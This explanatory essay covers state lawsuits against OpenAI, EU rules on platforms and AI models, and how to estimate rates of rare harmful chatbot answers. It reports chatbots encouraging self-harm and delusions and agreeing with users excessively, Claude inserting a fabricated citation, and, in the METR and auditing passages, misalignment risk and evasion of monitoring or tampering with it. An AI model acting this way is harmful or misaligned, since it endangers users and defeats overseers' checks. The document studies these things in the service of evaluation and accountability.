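Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that a count about children's data depended on a federal privacy law. As of August 21, the judge hadn't decided whether the case belonged there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

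On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026). The order would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Each state filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous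 agents.

The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $50,000 per violation. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would reverse the usual burden of proof, since OpenAI would have to show that a model was safe before developing it further.

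Texas later sued OpenAI under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Oregon did the same in November over child safety (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described an earlier Kentucky complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes.

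OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations in the October suits may all predate it. The states answer that it's far from clear the current version is less dangerous. Changes since then may not matter much for penalties, which punish past conduct. But a state that wants a court to order changes to ChatGPT needs evidence about the version people use now, and test results from 2025 are weak evidence about that version.

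### What Florida's allegations rest on

Florida bases its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and makes all its others only "upon information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them. The public statements are also the part of the case that was the same for everyone. Florida cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", messages telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and posts presenting it as a way to manage your health care.

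Florida counters these with evidence of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when a user entered an unsafe prompt. Florida also alleges that OpenAI spent one week on safety tests of GPT-4o that should have taken months, and it quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." If Florida can prove this with internal records, it will have a strong deception claim about safety testing, whatever the rate of bad answers.

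Other allegations come from test conversations. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as teenagers and obtained personalized plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. A journalist who simulated planning a mass shooting got a recommendation for a rifle. These tests are evidence that AI systems can produce harmful outputs, but they don't measure how often users receive them, because the testers were looking for failures.

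The most disturbing part of the complaint is its account of individual tragedies, including the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had long conversations with ChatGPT before his death, and a shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. Florida takes many details from other people's lawsuits and from news reports. In some of these cases, the conversations may be strong evidence that ChatGPT contributed to a death. But a court can't determine from these cases, or from the private suits in California, how often this happens.

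Florida does cite several rates, but none of them is the rate at which ChatGPT gives Floridians dangerous answers:

- About 45% of questions about world events produced errors in a study of several AI assistants, including ChatGPT. The figure combines the assistants and concerns news, where most errors injure nobody.
- In a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month 90% of the time. Clark tested ten chatbots, so this means nine of the ten, and it doesn't tell us how often any one of them would do it.
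- ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations analyzed by *The Washington Post*. The conversations were ones that users had chosen to share, and agreeing with someone is often harmless.
- ChatGPT agreed with one user, Allan Brooks, in 86% of its messages during a long delusional episode. This comes from real logs, but they are one man's logs.
- In a survey of teenagers who use chatbots, 13% reported exposure to suicidal messages. This is a rate per person, but it covers chatbots in general and relies on what the teenagers remember.

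The state also cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues to argue that people who consult a chatbot misdiagnose themselves as often as people who don't. This argument supports the deception claim, because a product advertised as a medical aid should be better than nothing. It is less useful for proving injury. The control group was better at recognizing illnesses, and the state would have a stronger case for injury if it cited that result.

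The difference matters because Florida has also sued for negligence, which requires it to show that OpenAI's carelessness was a substantial cause of harm to the state and its citizens. Attorneys general can avoid the rules on class certification, but they still have to connect the conduct to the loss when they ask for damages.

### What the cases against Meta decided

Social media feeds are the closest precedent, because an algorithm chooses different posts for every user. The states that sued Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, didn't have to show a jury the typical Instagram feed, which would have been impossible.

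New Mexico's evidence against Meta included internal documents, testimony from former employees, and accounts that state investigators had opened in the names of invented children. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about safety and had taken unconscionable advantage of children. It set a $375 million penalty. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce what the court had found to be a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware.

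The law allowed at most $5,000 per violation, so the penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. One juror told the Associated Press that the jury had compromised on an estimate of how many teenagers the platforms affected and then applied the maximum to each violation. The jury therefore based its count on an estimate of people affected, without a measured rate of harmful posts. This approach helps states suing OpenAI, although an appeals court could look more closely at how a jury reached such a number.

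Other states used more statistical evidence in a 2023 complaint, which compared two of Meta's figures for Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. Meta had told the public that less than 0.05% of views were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In an internal survey, 6.7% of users reported seeing self-harm content in the previous week. The survey may have included posts that Meta's rules allowed, but the two figures could differ this much even if both used the same definition. Someone who looks at 200 posts a week, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking the rule, has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one that does. The states argued that publishing only the smaller number gave parents a false impression.

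Chatbot companies could mislead people in the same way without publishing false numbers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a user who receives 20 answers a week has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer in a year. A state would want to know whether the company had calculated this yearly risk when it advertised the per-answer rate.

The states' case against Meta went to trial but settled before a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), though Fortune puts the total at $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026) and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures (Meta, 2026). The settlement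 is evidence of what states can obtain, but no court decided whether their statistics proved harm.

Feeds and chatbots also differ legally. Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from much of the liability for what their users post, so the states concentrated on Meta's design decisions and public statements. These also happened to be common to all users. OpenAI would have more trouble using that defense, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. States could therefore sue over the answers directly, but they would then have to deal with how the answers vary from user to user.

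### What the European Union requires before anyone sues

EU law makes companies do more of the work by requiring them to study the risks of their own services. The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission must first designate the service, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company.

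A designated company has to assess the systemic risks its service creates at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's physical or mental well-being. The company has to consider how severe and probable each risk is, then take reasonable measures against it. A company that does this badly can break the law even if nobody can identify an injured user, and fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

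In 2024, TikTok launched a program in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission raised concerns about addiction among children and opened proceedings because TikTok hadn't submitted a risk assessment before the launch. TikTok withdrew the program within months, without the Commission having to show how many children the rewards had harmed.

Each year the company must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it is meeting these duties. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor can find that a company assessed its risks properly without finding that the risks are low, so a positive opinion is poor evidence that few users are being harmed.

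Article 40 gives outsiders access to data that could answer that question. The Commission and national regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and require a company to explain how its algorithms work. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risk, under a procedure that took effect in October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if complying would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. No American attorney general's office has to share its investigative powers with academics, and European researchers may be the first outsiders to measure some of these rates.

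The Act covers chatbots only partly. X is a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok. ChatGPT's position is less clear, because the Act was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was considering whether to designate it. A designation limited to search might leave out conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching, including many that give medical or emotional advice.

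Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test their models, including with adversarial prompts. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, though they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

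The threshold for acting under the AI Act is fairly low. A serious incident is one that led directly or indirectly to a death or other serious harm. Developers who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a suspected risk. The Commission can then request documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal.

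But "systemic" excludes many of the harms this kind of evidence is about. The code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks to public health, but a chatbot that gives bad advice about headaches to one user in 10,000 may never reach the level at which the Act's strictest duties apply.

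### Why safety evaluators need an upper bound

Penalties concern what a company has already done, but safety evaluators usually have to predict what will happen if a company releases a model. For that, they need an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers, a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, and not just a best estimate.

Suppose a company decides that it will accept at most 100 extra injuries a year from answers about urgent symptoms. With 100 million relevant conversations and an added injury probability of 2 percentage points per harmful answer, the highest acceptable rate is:

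$$r_{max} = \frac{100}{100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

An evaluator might estimate the rate at 1 in 50,000, which would mean 40 injuries a year. But if the data are also compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the release could cause 200 injuries a year, and the evaluator hasn't shown that the model meets the company's limit, even though the estimate appears to. More testing might lower the upper bound on the rate, or the company could add a safeguard and test again.

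A state seeking penalties for harmful answers must prove that at least a certain number occurred, whereas a safety evaluator must plan for how many there could be. The interval for unsafe answers about diabetic nerve pain is roughly 6.5% to 13%, so an attorney general should rely on a figure near 6.5% and an evaluator should plan for one near 13%. They could accept the same data and still disagree about what to do next.

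An upper bound also holds only if conditions after release resemble those in the test. People may use a released model for purposes the evaluator never tried, or the company may connect it to new tools or stored memories. Running more test conversations of the same kind won't reveal these problems. A catastrophe that might happen once has no meaningful rate to sample, so evaluators have to argue from the model's abilities, the safeguards around it and signs of what it tends to do.

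METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an argument like this in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

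METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because passing an evaluation is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model would pass the evaluation 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the evaluator's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces it only to 9.5%, so the company would learn almost nothing, even though it could report the same successful result in both cases.

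Greater capability would also remove METR's main reason for agreeing. Its conclusion might be right for the models of July 2026 but be weak evidence about their successors.

### How much an auditor can confirm

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version could not have known this.

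In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels that would show readers how much an auditor was able to check. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's finding, so an auditor could reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
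| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface and some internal information | No evidence in three weeks of testing that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, incident records, staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
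| 3, high | Years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a first-level audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, and thought either would cost several million dollars a year.

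The second level would fix a basic weakness in much outside testing by having auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company offers to the public. Findings would also expire when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. Otherwise, a company could keep citing a good result for a version of the model it no longer offers.

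The proposal covers ordinary harm to users as well as catastrophes, and it names addiction and help with self-harm among the risks auditors should examine. But its example findings concern what a model can do, whether a company followed its procedures, or whether it trained something in secret, and none is a rate of harmful answers. An auditor with complete access to a company's models and staff would still have to sample real conversations, and have people judge them, to find out how often users were getting dangerous advice.

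## How many outputs must be sampled to measure a rare failure?

The number of answers an auditor has to sample depends on how rare the dangerous ones are. If the true rate is $p$ and the auditor draws $n$ answers at random, the share of dangerous answers in the sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends $z = 1.96$ standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

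An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when the rate is 30%, but it makes an estimate of 0.01% worthless. For rare failures it is therefore better to use the relative margin of error, $r$, which is the half-width of the interval divided by the rate:

$$r = \frac{z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{z^2(1-p)}{r^2p}$$

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, and $np$ is the expected number of dangerous answers, or hits, in the sample. The margin is then about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of hits. A sample with 100 hits gives ±20%, and about 400 hits give ±10%, whether they come from 4,000 answers or 4 million. The 744 observations in *Tyson Foods* could support an average because every worker spent some time dressing, but 744 chatbot answers would probably include no example of a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers.

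### The sampling dispute in *Concord v. Anthropic*

In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to choose $r$ in a lawsuit that Concord and other music publishers had brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. The publishers wanted to know how often people asked Claude for the lyrics, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of records from the six months at issue, too many to search in full. The court's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" and barred it from arguing later that the sample didn't represent the whole period.

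Anthropic's expert was one of its own data scientists, Olivia Chen. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, used the formula above. There was no pilot study to supply $p$, so Chen tried several low values. At a rate of 0.006% and a relative margin of 25%, the calculation is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99994}{0.25^2 \times 0.00006} \approx 1{,}024{,}365$$

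Anthropic offered 1 million records. The publishers accepted the 0.006% for the sake of argument but wanted a margin of 5%. Making the margin five times smaller takes 25 times as many records, and they asked for about 24.5 million. (The formula gives 25.6 million. A correction for the finite number of records may explain the difference.)

The publishers' main objection, in the *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), was that Anthropic had assumed one rate for many different kinds of prompts and outputs. A sample that is big enough for one kind can be far too small for another:

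| True share of records | 1 million records | 5 million records | 24.5 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 60 hits, ±25% | 300 hits, ±11% | 1,470 hits, ±5% |
| 0.0006% | 6 hits, too few for a useful estimate | 30 hits, ±36% | 147 hits, ±16% |
| 0.00006% | Probably no hits or one | 3 hits, too few for a useful estimate | 15 hits, about ±50% |

So the publishers had a point about rarer outputs, but their example was less convincing. They wanted the sample to capture events such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to search for their lyrics, but a random sample is a bad way to look for one person's conversation. If there were 500 million records (the court sealed the actual number), even a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular one. The March order had already given the publishers a better method by requiring Anthropic to identify its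 own employees' accounts.

Anthropic replied that the publishers were contradicting themselves, because their complaint alleged that millions of records contained the word "lyric". If requests for lyrics were that common, Anthropic argued, 1 million records would be more than enough. That is a fair answer for lyrics requests as a whole, but it doesn't address the rarer kinds.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as random. Anthropic wanted every record from the six months to have the same chance of selection, while the publishers wanted records from fixed days around the filing of the lawsuit. Chen objected that people use Claude differently on weekends, that its user base was growing fast, and that the days around the filing would include tests by the publishers' own agents. These are good objections if the aim is to estimate a rate for the whole period. But the publishers had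 a legitimate interest in the weeks before the suit, when Anthropic had less reason to tighten its safeguards, and Anthropic's method would have drawn relatively few records from them.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen adopted part of each side's position. At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins from 5% to 25% and Chen accepted 10% to 50%, so their ranges overlapped from 10% to 25%. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set the margin at about 11.3%, which means sampling 5 million records and, at the assumed rate, finding about 300 hits. The order required random samples of equal size from the 27 days before the suit and the five months after it.

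When the sample is split this way, each half should contain about 150 hits, so the margin for each period is ±16%. If Claude's traffic had been constant, the period before the suit would supply half of the sample but only 15% of the six months' records. Suppose the rate was 0.010% before the suit and 0.004% after it. Dividing total hits by total sampled records would give 0.007%, while the true rate for the six months would be 0.0049%. The two halves therefore need to be weighted by their share of traffic, which makes the margin for the whole period about ±14% rather than ±11.3%.

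The judge also struck paragraph 9 of Chen's declaration, which defended the 25% margin. A footnote there cited an article with a nonexistent title and the wrong two authors. Dukanovic (2025) explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that Anthropic's lawyers had asked Claude to format the citation, and that Claude had introduced both errors, though the link was correct. The real article supports Chen, recommending relative margins between 10% and 50% for rare events. The judge called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and said it had damaged the credibility of the whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision. She still used Chen's formula and assumed rate, neither of which depended on paragraph 9.

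A sampling protocol for ChatGPT logs in the suits against OpenAI later reused the 5 million figure. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of ±11% only for something that happens about six times in 100,000 records, so treating it as a general standard would be a mistake.

By October 2025, the publishers planned to show that Claude's guardrails had failed at least a certain number of times, and the two sides were fighting over evidence of how often the guardrails had worked, according to the *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). The random sample can help estimate how often each happened for ordinary users. The publishers' investigators wrote their prompts to get lyrics, so those prompts don't show how often the guardrails failed or worked in ordinary use.

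### When a test finds no failures

The formula breaks down when there are no hits. The estimated rate is then zero and so is the width of the interval, which would make a clean run of ten conversations look like proof of perfect safety. Instead, an evaluator can ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean run very surprising. If each of $n$ independent conversations fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

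$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no failures in 10,000 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Over a billion conversations, that rate would produce 300,000 failures.

In the earlier example, a company would accept at most one dangerous answer in 20,000. To show that a model meets this limit, an evaluator needs 60,000 conversations without a failure. But a model that fails once in 50,000 conversations, well inside the limit, has only a 30% chance of passing this test. With about 240,000 conversations, the evaluator could allow up to six failures and still keep the upper bound on the failure rate below 1 in 20,000, and the same model would pass about 80% of the time. Showing that a fairly safe model is safe enough therefore takes many more conversations than the 3/n rule suggests.

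### Repeated prompts and repeat users

Both calculations assume independent observations. Evaluators often write a few hundred prompts and run each one many times, and the answers to one prompt tend to fail or succeed together. If $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same prompt, the effective sample size is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

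With 200 prompts, 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to 10,000/25.5, or about 390, independent ones. If no answer fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.8%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent answers. The evaluator then has to assume a value for the correlation, because a test without failures gives no information about whether failures cluster. If the correlation were 1, meaning that each prompt always fails or never does, the 10,000 answers would be equivalent to only 200 independent ones.

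Running 10,000 different prompts once each gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than running fewer prompts repeatedly, but repetition helps show which prompts are risky at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. The larger percentages count every request with even one harmful answer in 10,000, so they are not failure rates. But a test with one answer per prompt would have missed nearly all of those requests.

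If a sample is clustered, resampling whole clusters gives a confidence interval that accounts for the dependence within them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared pairs of peer reviews of 82 scientific papers. Pairs about the same paper aren't independent, so the study drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept each paper's pairs together, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. An evaluator can likewise resample prompts or users, keeping each one's outputs together.

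Failures can also cluster among a few users. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which people had been using to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. They collected 2 million public Grok conversations in February and March 2026. Grok had made an image in 50,041 of the conversations they could analyze, and they confirmed this misuse in 1,526 of those, or 3.05%. 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth.

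Because the researchers sampled conversations rather than users, this clustering doesn't invalidate their estimate for those weeks, and the margin of error from chance alone is about ±5%. But the clustering does make prediction harder. If those nine people had left X, the rate would have been about 2.4%, well below the interval.

In the same data, the rate depends heavily on the unit counted. The cases make up 3.05% of the image conversations and 0.07% of all the Grok conversations collected, and they involve 4.2% of the users who requested images. Counting messages would give another figure. For example, if 999 of 1,000 conversations are harmless and ten messages long, and the other contains 500 messages encouraging a delusion, then one person is in danger, and 4.8% of the messages but only 0.1% of the conversations are harmful.

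For most claims about dangerous advice, the conversation is the best unit. A message that looks harmless on its own can be dangerous given the messages before it, and counting messages gives too much weight to a few very long exchanges. The user is a better unit for estimating injuries or how many people a company exposed, and for any failure that builds up over several conversations through stored memories. When the user is the unit, the auditor should sample users first and then read several conversations from each, treating each user as a cluster.

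An image that Grok posts on X may have thousands of viewers, while a private chatbot answer usually has one reader, so a study of public posts must also choose whether to count outputs or views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest counts views, so that a harmful post with a million views counts a million times as much as a harmful post with one.

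### When the classifier makes mistakes

Few organizations can pay people to read 5 million answers, so a classifier usually does it, often another language model acting as a judge. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it does not flag. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity can still greatly overestimate the rate of a rare failure. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the classifier reads a million answers. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful answers and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That makes 5,895 flags, or 0.59% of all answers, which is almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged answers are harmful.

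If we know both error rates, we can work backward from the share of flagged answers, $f$. The correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it out for judge models:

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.005895 - 0.005}{0.895} = 0.001$$

This recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example assumes that we know the specificity exactly. The corrected rate would be 0.21% if we believed the specificity was 99.6%, and 0.044% if we believed it was 99.45%. People would have to label about 76,000 harmless answers by hand to measure the classifier's false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is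 little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. Error rates measured on one model's answers also may not hold for another's.

For rare failures, false alarms usually distort the measured rate more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling model mainly to avoid false alarms, and when the measured rate jumps, it has people check the items that most affect it before treating the rise as real.

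A classifier that misses most failures makes the failure rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in automated transaction agents. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate without human labels. The 3/n bound doesn't apply because it assumes that the evaluator detects every failure. If a judge is known to catch one failure in five and flags none of 10,000 outputs, the upper bound is 15 failures in 10,000, not 3.

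The best method for rare failures is usually to have people check the answers that the classifier flags. In the example, they would read 5,895 answers instead of a million and remove the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the classifier did not flag, although this gives only a fairly loose bound on how many harmful answers it missed. If they read 10,000 of those and find nothing harmful, the classifier could still have missed about 300 harmful answers in the million.

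Fontana and colleagues thoroughly checked the conversations their model flagged. One of the researchers reviewed all 2,643 and rejected 1,117. The check for missed cases was much smaller, covering 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. The researchers report that the model caught about 98% of the true cases in this check and conclude that it probably missed few overall. But the real data contained about 18 unflagged conversations for every flagged one, and the 98% doesn't take this into account. A single miss among the 100 unflagged conversations would produce that figure. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were true cases, the model missed about 470 of them, and the true rate was about 4%, not 3%. One miss in 100 is so little evidence that the model could have missed anywhere from a dozen to more than 2,000.

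Three researchers who labeled those 200 conversations independently also disagreed about whether some images were intimate and whether they showed a real person. Settling such disagreements takes a more precise definition, not a bigger sample or a better correction.

### Sampling where failures are more likely

An auditor who has some idea where failures occur can get more hits for the same money through stratified sampling, which means dividing the conversations into groups, sampling each group separately, and weighting the results by group size. In the earlier migraine example, users with the stored note made up 1% of conversations and got dangerous reassurance 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.005% for everyone else. A simple random sample of 1 million conversations would include about 10,000 from users with the note, yielding 50 hits and a margin of ±28% for their group. If the auditor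 takes 100,000 of the 1 million from that group, its margin falls to ±9%, and the margin for the overall rate falls from about ±20% to ±15%. Stratifying therefore helps a disparity claim much more than a prevalence claim.

Pinterest goes further by giving every post its own chance of selection. This chance is normally roughly proportional to the post's views multiplied by a risk score from another model, so reviewers see more posts that are both popular and suspicious. To correct the resulting bias, the estimate gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be selected. A small constant added to the risk score ensures that every post can be selected, even one the model considers safe. The score doesn't affect the label a post receives.

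Sampling by risk score can make the estimate less precise when the risk model is wrong. A harmful post with a very low score will seldom be selected, but it gets a large weight when it is. Suppose 98 posts in a sample have a weight of 1 and two have a weight of 50. Effective sample size, which Pinterest tracks daily, is usually calculated by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Here it is 198²/5,098, so the 100 posts give about as much precision as eight equally weighted posts.

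A similar method, importance sampling, works on the answers to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations to push it toward harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write that exact text, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If the original is a thousand times less likely to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

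If the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005, the estimate for the original is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers directly from the original would probably have produced no failures. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

An outsider can't use this method on ChatGPT, because it requires access to the model's internals and to the exact probability of each text. The method also estimates the risk of only one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor estimate of the risk when users phrase the same request differently.

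### Forecasting from a small test

An evaluator can also try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Jones and colleagues start from the probability that each test query produces the bad behavior. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows.

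Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 1%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries cuts the value by a third. The method assumes that this pattern continues, so the next two values would be 3.1 and 2.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues take logarithms a second time and then fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

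They tested this on dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case in up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. That is useful for a safety evaluator, because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake. But a factor of ten is a very wide margin by the standards of *Concord*, and the forecasts extrapolate from only ten data points. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now old.

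The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. These experiments used queries that another model wrote to extract dangerous information, so we can't use their forecasts to estimate how often an ordinary user gets bad medical advice. The worst query matters most when one failure would be a catastrophe. But to estimate a harm such as 200 injuries a year, we need the average probability of failure over all queries, including the millions whose individual risk is tiny.

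Averages can also hide rare, severe failures, which tail measures capture. Two chatbots can have the same average harm score if one is slightly harmful on every prompt and the other is harmless on 95% of prompts and very harmful on the rest. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three judge models to score 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. It then combined these scores and averaged the results for each model's worst 5% of prompts, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk.

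They argue that models with similar averages can have very different tails, but their main results give this limited support. Ranking the eleven models by tail instead of average swaps only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better average (0.45 against 0.46) and a slightly worse tail (3.78 against 3.50).

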